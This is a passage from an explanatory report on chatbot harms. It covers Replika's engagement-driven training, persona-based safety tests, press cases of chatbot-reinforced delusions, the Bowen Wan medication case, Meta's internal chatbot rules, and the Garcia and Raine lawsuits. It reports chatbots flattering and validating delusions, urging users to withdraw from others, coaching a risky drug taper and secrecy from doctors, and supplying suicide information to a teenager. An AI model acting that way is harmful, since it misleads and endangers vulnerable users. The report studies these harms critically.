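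Finally, a company that counts long or frequent use as success has little reason to change any of this. XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. In May 2023, Luka told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it refined Replika's model using users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", their ratings of how a conversation felt, and snippets of the surrounding chat. These reactions are similar to the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI later blamed for part of GPT-4o's flattery. If lonely people pressed "love" when the companion said it missed them, the training could have encouraged clinginess in the same way, but whether that happened at Replika is a guess.

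Ratings and hours of use also reflect only what a person wants at that moment. Knox and colleagues compare satisfying that want to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

### What companions say to people at risk

Conversations with companions are mostly private, so Zhang, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used 35,390 excerpts from conversations that 10,149 Replika users had posted online. They sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories: relational transgressions (such as manipulation), harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, false information and violations of privacy. They also distinguished cases in which the chatbot started the harmful behaviour from cases in which it went along with the user. Eom and colleagues cite the study for examples of companions encouraging violence and dismissing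 users in crisis. Like the screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery, the excerpts show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) avoided that problem in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* by simulating the users. They wrote nine personas, representing people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and men from the "incel" community, an online subculture where misogyny is common. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then played each persona in conversation with Replika, using paid accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode.

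Each persona first spent time getting acquainted with its companion, because the app may treat a new account differently. The persona then went through a series of risky scenarios, each up to 15 turns long. Some scenarios were specific to the persona's condition, and others, such as infidelity or sharing bank details, were common to all personas. Another language model, GPT-5, labelled the resulting 1,674 exchanges as harmful or harmless. Its labels matched a human's in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges checked by hand.

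The classifier judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate varied a good deal between personas.

| Simulated user | Harmful replies overall | Highest rate among the scenarios specific to that user |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Making up for eating, and social judgement (62.5% each) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people (46.9%) |
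| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | No harmful replies in any of the four |

The app supported or mirrored what the persona had said in 90.9% of all replies, and redirected the conversation or set a boundary in only 4.7%. Its tone was mostly curious and caring, with almost no disapproval, and open hostility was rare. Support is usually harmless, but when a persona said it intended to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

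The results for depression bear most directly on dependence. Replika gave no harmful replies when the persona expressed active suicidal thoughts, and few when the thoughts were passive. But when the persona talked about withdrawing from other people, nearly half of the replies were harmful. One reply was, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." One possible explanation is that Luka had prepared the app for suicidal crises, which are widely recognised as emergencies, but had done much less about replies that sound kind while discouraging someone from seeing their friends.

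These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the researchers chose the scenarios to provoke harmful replies. The figure for withdrawal also comes from only two personas and about 30 replies. The pattern did hold on a second app, Character.AI, which gave harmful replies 35.7% of the time with the same personas and scenarios. Neither experiment could measure dependence itself, because it develops in a person over months and simulated users have no real relationships that could suffer.

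### Harm from attachment and harm from losing it

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults recruited from AI companion communities on Reddit. The interviewees had used Replika, Nomi.AI, Kindroid, ChatGPT and other systems for between four months and five years. The researchers sorted bad experiences into ordinary annoyance, risk of harm and harm that had already happened.

Interviewees mostly discussed dependence as a risk. They often called the apps addictive, and one who described themselves as a positive advocate for AI warned of "catastrophic emotional consequences" if a platform or model shut down. The ChatGPT user who missed GPT-4o said they could see their own emotional dependence and that it was their biggest concern, but they kept using ChatGPT. Many others also understood the risks quite well and kept using the apps, so it is doubtful that warnings alone would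 help much.

Interviewees had already suffered harm from losing a companion. One said that the change of model felt like their companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion after a Kindroid update, and had worried about deletion ever since. The interviews took place three months before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so interviewees who spoke of losing that model meant its first withdrawal.

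Safety measures could also hurt users. When one user told ChatGPT about a feeling, the system moved the conversation to a different mode, with a changed tone and a blue badge at the bottom. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said. Others ran into filters when they discussed women's sexual health. Few interviewees wanted no safeguards at all. One supported intervention when there was a risk of suicide but objected to restrictions that removed the companion's personality. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which didn't change the tone of the conversation.

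A developer can face complaints for letting some users become dependent on a companion app, and also for later making the app less warm or withdrawing it, which hurts those same users because they are attached to it. The timing and manner of a change therefore probably matter. Knox and colleagues suggest planning for a product's end in advance, for example with insurance to keep the service running or a contractual duty to release the code. Eom and colleagues recommend notice of major model changes and a way to appeal against disruptive safety interventions.

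The harm that interviewees most often said they had suffered themselves was unrequested sexual or violent content, not dependence. One user, who had chosen a Nomi.AI companion mainly to work through emotions, tried for weeks to stop it from bringing up a sexual fetish and eventually deleted it. App-store reviewers had made similar complaints about Replika before the Italian order, nearly three years earlier.

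Some interviewees had tried to report the behaviour to the companies. One said that a lead developer answered complaints on a forum by suggesting that users must have prompted it themselves. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator who suspected them of trying to break the app's restrictions. The study did not check these accounts with the companies. It also recruited only people still active in companion communities, so it mostly missed those who had quit or come to serious harm.

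### Evidence that companions help

Many users say that these apps are good for them. De Freitas and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and, in some cases, fewer suicidal thoughts. They also cite their own study, which found causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. Knox and colleagues write that simple voice-based chatbots can assist autistic adolescents and people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, PC Gamer found users describing the relationships as lifelines for their mental health.

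Most of this evidence is self-report from people who chose to use the app and stayed, and people who got nothing out of it have probably left. De Freitas and colleagues make a similar criticism of the research on dependence. They call it anecdotal and say that people with mental health problems may be more likely to use such apps. The evidence on both sides is therefore weaker than the number of studies suggests, though the causal finding on loneliness supports the case for benefit more strongly than testimony alone does.

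A companion app can relieve someone's loneliness in the evening and still leave them with fewer friends a year later, and a short study would detect only the relief. If the relief is real, losing the app is more serious, because the people it has helped most are likely to lose the most when a company changes or retires it.

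## What did journalists find out about delusions and about Meta's chatbot rules?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist and professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned about chatbot-related delusions before anyone had verified a case. He had experimented with ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. He described the concern in an August 2023 editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

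In *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Dolan (2025) summarizes Østergaard's reasoning. A chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this tension could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot also confirmed their far-fetched ideas. In his invented examples of such delusions, one person believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot, and another believes that they and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

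The editorial had few readers at first. Its monthly views rose from about 100 in May 2025 to more than 1,300 in June, when the press was publishing cases. Users, and more often their relatives, had been writing to Østergaard since 2023 with stories that resembled his examples.

In a second editorial, in August 2025, he linked the problem to sycophancy and, Dolan writes, compared the effect to Bayesian accounts of psychosis, in which a person gives too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it. An example with invented numbers shows how constant agreement could do this. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery. He asks a frank expert, who endorses 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Her approval is four times as likely if the discovery is real, so it should raise his estimate to about 31%. Approval from three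 such experts, each judging independently, should raise it to about 88%.

Approval from a chatbot that endorses everything should leave the estimate at 10%, because the chatbot would have approved whether or not the idea was right. But if the man treats three compliments from it like the verdicts of three frank experts, he ends up 88% sure of something nobody has checked. On this account, a chatbot can deepen a delusion just by agreeing. In some of the cases reporters found, the chatbot also introduced new ideas.

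### The cases reporters collected in 2025

In May 2025 Rolling Stone published accounts from people whose partners had come to see ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. One of them, a teacher, had posted on Reddit about her long-term partner, who believed ChatGPT was a divine mentor. The chatbot called him "spiral starchild" and "river walker", Dolan reports, and urged him to outgrow his human relationships. Other people had spouses who thought the chatbot was alive, or that they had brought it to life themselves. The people who gave these accounts may have seen only a little of the conversations behind the changes they described.

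Futurism, a technology news site, obtained some of the conversations in similar cases and showed them to Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University. She was concerned about the conversations and the business behind them, saying, "The incentive is to keep you online." Her reading of the chats is expert evidence, but she was inferring the incentive.

Kashmir Hill's June 2025 New York Times article, *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, relied more on chat logs. Its main subject was Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was "one of the Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within. It also encouraged him to change his medication. Torres talked to it for up to 16 hours a day before he realised something was wrong.

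He and his mother told Hill that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. He gave Hill a transcript of more than 2,000 pages from a single week, and a psychologist who looked at parts of it called the exchanges dangerous.

Hill also wrote about a man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic relationship with ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law, his behaviour became erratic, and he died after charging at police officers with a knife. OpenAI told Hill that it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the trouble starts with the user, which fits this man better than it fits Torres.

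Rolling Stone covered the same man, who believed he had found a conscious being called Juliet in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had taken her away from him, so a count of press reports could easily include him twice. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported another fatal case. A 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness had come to believe that people around him were conspiring against him, and ChatGPT appeared to confirm his suspicions. Østergaard said these two cases were probably the most extreme the press had reported and that such outcomes were very rare.

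Hill wrote that she and her colleagues had been receiving messages from people who believed ChatGPT had shown them hidden knowledge and who were alerting the press on its advice. The cases that reached newspapers were therefore partly those in which the delusion included a secret that the world had to know. A person who quietly came to believe that their neighbours were watching them would have had less reason to write to the Times.

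### What OpenAI had heard

In November 2025 Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published the investigation of OpenAI cited earlier on the flattering update. By then the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

According to their interviews with OpenAI staff, Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users in March 2025, weeks before the update. The users said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails brought the behaviour to the company's attention. OpenAI was already searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence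 campaigns, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

So users had told OpenAI's leaders about the problem before any of these articles appeared. But the users who wrote these emails were delighted with the product, and whoever read them had to recognise the enthusiasm as a possible symptom. A company that judges its product by how much people like it could easily mistake such emails for good news, though Altman at least found them strange enough to pass on.

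### What chat logs can and cannot prove

The full log of a conversation is much better evidence than someone's memory of it because it shows the order of events, including who first brought up an idea, whether the user expressed doubts and how the chatbot replied to them. If several logs from people who have never met show the same progression, coincidence is unlikely to explain it. Østergaard's university describes a common pattern in the press stories, in which harmless conversations gradually became severely problematic.

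Clinicians who read the logs can say whether a user's messages look like mania or paranoia and whether the replies were likely to make things worse. But they can't examine the user through the logs, which contain nothing about drugs, sleep or family history unless the user mentions them. Østergaard therefore wants mental health professionals to publish descriptions of patients they have examined themselves. He also wants interviews with people who have had such delusions, and experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity change while they use a chatbot.

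*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, an early clinical report of this kind, includes the content of the patient's chats. The patient had been using the chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it described his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. He had delusions and slept badly but did not hallucinate, which matches the press accounts. But his doctors attributed the psychosis to drugs, which a reporter with only the chats might have missed.

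Press cases also don't show how common the problem is. To appear in the Times' count, a person had to become unwell, they or a relative had to suspect the chatbot, and somebody had to talk to a reporter. The true number of cases is probably higher than 50, but nobody can tell from the articles how much higher.

Østergaard's team searched the medical records of a known population, about 54,000 Danish patients with mental illnesses, and found more than 180 notes mentioning AI chatbots, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. In dozens of patients, chatbot use appeared to have deepened the symptoms. The search could find only what clinicians had asked about and written down. It also covered only people who were already ill, which left out people like Torres. OpenAI can search far more conversations than any hospital or newspaper, and it has since published its own estimates.

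Cause is the hardest thing to establish from a chat log. Someone who is becoming manic tends to sleep less and talk more, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Sixteen hours a day on ChatGPT could be a cause of an episode, a symptom of it, or both, and the log would look much the same in each case. Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone has tested the hypothesis. Psychiatrists who have adopted the popular label "AI psychosis" are also careful about cause. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the label only as a description and makes no causal claim.

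Uncertainty about whether a chatbot caused harm matters less for testing, which needs only a pattern of replies that could plausibly do harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, including cases of psychosis, suicide and homicide. The researchers used GPT-5 to vary each case by age, gender and income, then ran the resulting 2,160 scenarios as long conversations with four models. A fifth model judged that 37% of the replies it classified made further harm more likely. It saw each reply without the earlier conversation, which is a serious limitation because the harms being studied build up over many messages.

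The study also shows how researchers lose detail when they turn news stories into data. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to the outcome in all 18 cases, which is more than the press reports could establish. One of the cases they classed as homicide appears to be that of the man who believed in Juliet, but he was the one who died.

### Bowen Wan's messages

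In October 2026 the Times used the same method to investigate a different harm. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died that February after cutting back the medication that controlled her epilepsy. Teddy Rosenbluth's article about her also ran in The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) and in The Indian Express as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*. None of the coverage suggests that Wan had a delusion, but her case is included here because her chats were extensive and reporters counted what was in them.

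Wan rarely left her apartment because she might have a seizure while out. From 2023 she used ChatGPT for advice on relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. In March 2025 she told it that she had "started to see you as a friend", and she began calling her parents in China less often. In November Amazon told her it would lay her off. She worried that her medication was affecting her speech and would count against her in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose.

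Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. In 2025 she sent an average of more than 1,500 a week. While she was reducing her medication, she expressed concern at least 158 times about the reduction.

One of these exchanges followed a phone call with her father, Qun Wan, in early February. She suddenly stopped talking, and he waited more than two minutes, calling her name. The next day she described the episode to ChatGPT and asked whether she should slow down. It told her there was "no need to worry too much about your health", The Indian Express reports. This is unusually good evidence because the log records the advice and her father remembers the symptom.

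The figure of 158 counts Wan's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so it shows that the chatbot had many chances to send her to a doctor but not how many it missed. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* says that ChatGPT reassured her "in some exchanges". To judge its usual behaviour, a reader would also need to know how often it reassured her when she expressed concern and how often it advised her to get help.

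Wan's parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026, the day the Times article appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, they acknowledge that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, but allege that it then drew up a plan for stopping the drug altogether. They also allege that it advised her to hide the plan from a doctor, praised her for refusing a blood test and explained her confusion and missing time as her brain adjusting. They allege that when she reported a seizure on 9 February, it encouraged her to continue. No court has ruled on these allegations.

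The medical examiner for King County, which includes Seattle, found that Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, the level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice.

To hold ChatGPT responsible for the death, a court would probably have to accept two causal claims. The first is that cutting the medication led to the death. The blood test and the returning symptoms support this, although people with severe epilepsy can also die this way while taking their medication. The second is that Wan would not have cut it, or not so far, without ChatGPT. Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medication on her own, so she might have tried it anyway. But she kept expressing doubts, and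 a firm answer to any of them might have changed her mind. The log makes the second claim plausible but can't prove it.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The older version was GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired the day after her estimated date of death. Better replies would help future users, but they don't explain why GPT-4o replied to Wan as it did.

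The Times disclosed a conflict of interest in the article: it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. It also had to translate at least some of the chats, because Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese. English quotations from those chats therefore depend on a translator's choices, and other outlets changed some of the wording further when they repeated it. For example, a reassurance that she had "absolutely no need to worry" became "absolutely not to worry" in Mint.

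The parents' lawyers also base an argument on OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), the family reads the rule against reproducing copyrighted text as a fixed limit, and the rule against giving medical advice as only a default that a user can override. If that reading is right, ChatGPT advised Wan partly because of how OpenAI had ranked its rules. A court would still have to infer that ranking from the structure of the document. At Meta, reporters found much more explicit rules.

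### Meta's written rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed romantic or sensual replies to a child, but barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

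A rule like this limits what a company's own tests can find. A contractor who followed the document would have marked a chatbot's flirting with a 14-year-old as acceptable. More testing would not have helped, because the testers would have applied the wrong standard. By contrast, OpenAI had a sound written standard on sycophancy but no test for it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, the company removed them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were wrong and conflicted with the company's policies. He said chatbots were not supposed to have such conversations with minors, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced this rule inconsistently.

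The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake. Some of the people who approved such a long document may not have read every example, but somebody wrote the examples, and a limit that mentions an age suggests that the writer had thought about where to draw the line. Meta must have foreseen the conduct itself, because the rules described it. The document does not prove that the people who approved it expected children to come to harm. They may have thought the conversations were harmless, or not considered their effects. The document also does not show how many children had such conversations.

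Reporters had already found the behaviour by testing the product. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured. A company can say that about almost any outside test, and sometimes it is fair, but the objection was much less convincing once Reuters had obtained Meta's rules. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

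## What have the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths revealed and decided?

Reuters could report Meta's chatbot rules only because it had obtained a copy. A court can order a company to hand over such documents and can decide whether the company is responsible for a harm. Several families have sued companies, mostly Character.AI or OpenAI, after a teenager's death. Their cases have made public a lot about what chatbots wrote to the teenagers, but so far much less about what people inside the companies knew.

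Courts had already encountered one chatbot harm in Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 injury case against an airline, when the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Anyone with a legal database could check that the decisions did not exist, and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT admitted doing so. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths are much harder for courts to decide because the laws that might apply were written for other products.

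### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida that February. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, their former employer. The main public record of the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the order in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible case, so Conway's account of events is Garcia's, which no court has tested.

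Garcia alleges that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on the TV series *Game of Thrones*, and one of them asked him to stay faithful to her. Within a couple of months, according to Garcia, he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died.

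If this account is right, the teenager's parents and therapist all saw that something was wrong, but none of them knew to look at a chatbot. So an incident database could hardly have recorded the harm before his death.

Garcia's claims about Google concern what developers knew. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on LaMDA, a conversational model. She alleges that in 2021 they wanted to release it publicly and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to start Character.AI, and Garcia alleges they did so partly to get around Google's safety rules. In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired both founders.

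The alleged warning is relevant but very general. A research paper had made much the same point publicly in 2021, and neither the paper nor the employees predicted that a child would die. If the warning was given, it would place the problem at the research stage, the first of the five described earlier.

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all of Garcia's claims. They compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected. Their lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had shown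 that a chatbot resembles protected media, but had not explained how the resemblance mattered or why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the company would have to make that case through evidence-gathering.

Free-speech advocates objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a US group that defends free expression, calls the judge's analysis cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, is similarly critical. The objection has some force, because if a chatbot's words are not speech, a government could restrict its answers about politics as easily as its replies to a child in distress. But Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech. FIRE also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, and the case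 seems to have settled before any higher court took it up.

The other large dispute was whether Character.AI is a product. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Character.AI argued that this law covers tangible goods, not software, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Conway held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

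That distinction is easy to apply to some features. A missing age check is a defect in the app, and so perhaps is the animation that makes a character appear to be typing. The replies are harder to classify. Garcia alleges that many characters insisted they were real people. Those statements are expression, but the model's tendency to produce them comes from how the company trained and instructed it. Courts will probably have to decide whether replies count as defects or expression in almost every chatbot case, since most of the alleged harm comes through them.

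Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. One of them, aiding and abetting, requires that the defendant actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Google said it was only an investor and a supplier of cloud services. Conway found that the alleged internal reports and employee research, if real, could support an inference that Google knew. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism explained is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

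### What the settlement left unanswered

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Clare Duffy's CNN report *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). The terms were not available, and Character.AI and the families' lawyer declined to comment.

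When a family first sues, it can use only what it has and what others have published. Garcia had her son's messages, his journal and the founders' public remarks. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, Garcia (2025) cited two podcast interviews that Shazeer gave in 2023. Discovery would have let her lawyers demand the Google reports themselves, along with Character.AI's test results and its messages about young users. The lawyers could also have questioned the founders under oath about why they left Google.

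Once a case settles, the court can no longer compel any of this. Documents the two sides have already exchanged usually stay confidential unless someone files them in open court. The January settlements therefore left undecided what Google knew, whether a chatbot's output is speech, and whether the app caused Sewell's death. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

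A family may understandably settle anyway, because a trial can take years, the company's lawyers will examine the child's earlier troubles in detail, and the family may lose. By settling, the company avoids a verdict and the disclosure of its documents. Settlements probably hurt people outside the case most, including other parents and researchers who want to know whether the company had warnings.

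### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. On 14 October, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* described the settlements with five families as "preliminary". F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters, reported that the settlements were neither final nor paid.

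The lawsuits were only part of the reason. The company, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI specialists. Its active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to the chatbots, CNA reported. That would have raised its computing costs, and the company had failed to profit from it.

Bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against a company, though not automatically against other defendants such as Google. Character Technologies hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. These included private suits, investigations by foreign regulators and cases brought by US states. Kentucky had sued in January, alleging that the chatbots "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", and Pennsylvania had sued in May, alleging that one had posed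 as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. An overall deal might pay the remaining families sooner than separate trials would, but it would also prevent all of them from obtaining evidence through discovery.

The children's conversations became an issue because the company could sell them. Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, said the company had collected "some of the most private thoughts children have ever shared". She and the attorneys general of 39 other states asked the judge to protect the records. The states were also negotiating a settlement over allegations that chatbots had impersonated medical professionals and exposed children to sexualised and abusive interactions.

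On 2 December the company announced a buyer for the platform, a new firm called Smirks and Pangs. The firm would pay $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would pay $20 million to license the technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two payments together equal about five months of the company's losses. Adult users' chat histories would go to the buyer, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not, the company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It did not say what would happen to the children's records. Keeping them risks the children's privacy, but deleting them could destroy evidence that other families may need.

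The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. On 3 December, the attorneys general opposing the sales and a consumer data watchdog reviewing them both asked for a week's delay, according to Geoghegan (2026) in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

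In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. They allege that it validated his darkest thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. They found the conversations by searching his devices after his death.

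The parents say OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other problems, flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16. The parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation or alerted anyone.

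These scores would be powerful evidence if OpenAI's staff or systems had them at the time. But the parents wrote their complaint before discovery, and they don't explain how they got the figures. Their lawyers may have run the messages through the version of the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected. At one point the parents themselves move from what the system recorded to what a fuller analysis "would have revealed". OpenAI's internal logs, which the parents could seek through discovery, could settle whether it had the scores at the time.

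The parents also cite a claim that the moderation tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if one message in a thousand were about self-harm, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate and would miss every person in danger. To judge the tool, a court would need to know how many dangerous messages it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. The parents themselves say it gave a risk score of 0% to the last image Adam sent, which showed preparations for his suicide. That supports their argument that the safeguards were defective, but it weakens their claim that OpenAI already had everything it needed to recognise the danger.

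The parents' second set of allegations is about testing. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present Gemini, that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. An employee reportedly said, "We basically failed at the process." The parents also quote Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

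Almost all of this came from press reports and public statements. The complaint usefully gathers it in one place but adds little to what journalists had already found out about the launch. The hurried team that the parents mention was also responsible for catastrophic risks. Giving that team more time might not have helped a teenager in a long conversation about suicide, unless someone had used the time to test such conversations.

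The best evidence about testing came from OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5, which the parents cite. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single prompts, but 73.5% on one made up of longer conversations. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts before releasing it. The prompts in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length might not explain the whole drop. Still, people in distress tend to have long conversations, so a perfect score on single prompts would have been falsely reassuring.

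In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts and other risk factors began years before he used it. It blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

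The two accounts partly overlap. The parents acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, which they call perfunctory, and they count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still have behaved dangerously in many other replies. Each side has chosen the count that supports its case, so a jury would need to read the conversations in order, especially those from the last weeks.

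### What the parents have to prove

The Raines make seven claims, but most of them depend on four legal ideas.

The first is design defect. Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Showing that a safer design was available helps with the second test. The Raines argue that one was, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and could have ended conversations about suicide just as firmly. OpenAI could reply that a user who can't get song lyrics loses very little, but a suicidal person whose conversation is cut off might have nobody else to talk to. A design that stopped discussing methods but kept directing the person to human help would avoid that problem, and it seems a fairer comparison.

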